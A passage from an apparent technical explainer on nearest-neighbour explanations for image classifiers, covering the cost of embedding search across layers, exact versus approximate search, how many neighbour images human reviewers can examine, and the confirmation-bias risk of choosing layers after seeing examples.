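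Search time grows in the same way. Comparing one input with 50,000 flattened embeddings from the first block takes about 10 billion multiplications, while using the averaged embeddings takes 3.2 million. Captum compares the input with every training example at every chosen layer.

Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing to avoid a full comparison. This method groups embeddings so that similar ones tend to land together, then searches only the matching groups. Google's approximate search also searches only some of its groups, 5% by default, and building the index can take several hours. Approximate methods can miss true neighbours, and may miss more at one layer than at another, so it is safer to use exact search while choosing a layer and switch to a faster method afterwards.

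Using more layers also gives readers more images to examine. Nine layers with ten neighbours each would put 90 images next to every prediction. Three layers with five neighbours each would put 15, which a person can take in, though that is still a lot for someone who checks hundreds of predictions a day. The user studies of neighbours all used a single deep layer, so nobody knows whether people judge predictions better with several.

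More layers also give a reader more chances to find examples that fit what they already believe. A developer who suspects a background shortcut will probably find some layer where a few neighbours share a background. Choosing the layers before looking at the examples reduces this risk. For everyday use, a display could show the penultimate layer's neighbours first and add a middle layer's neighbours only when credibility is low or the two layers' labels disagree.
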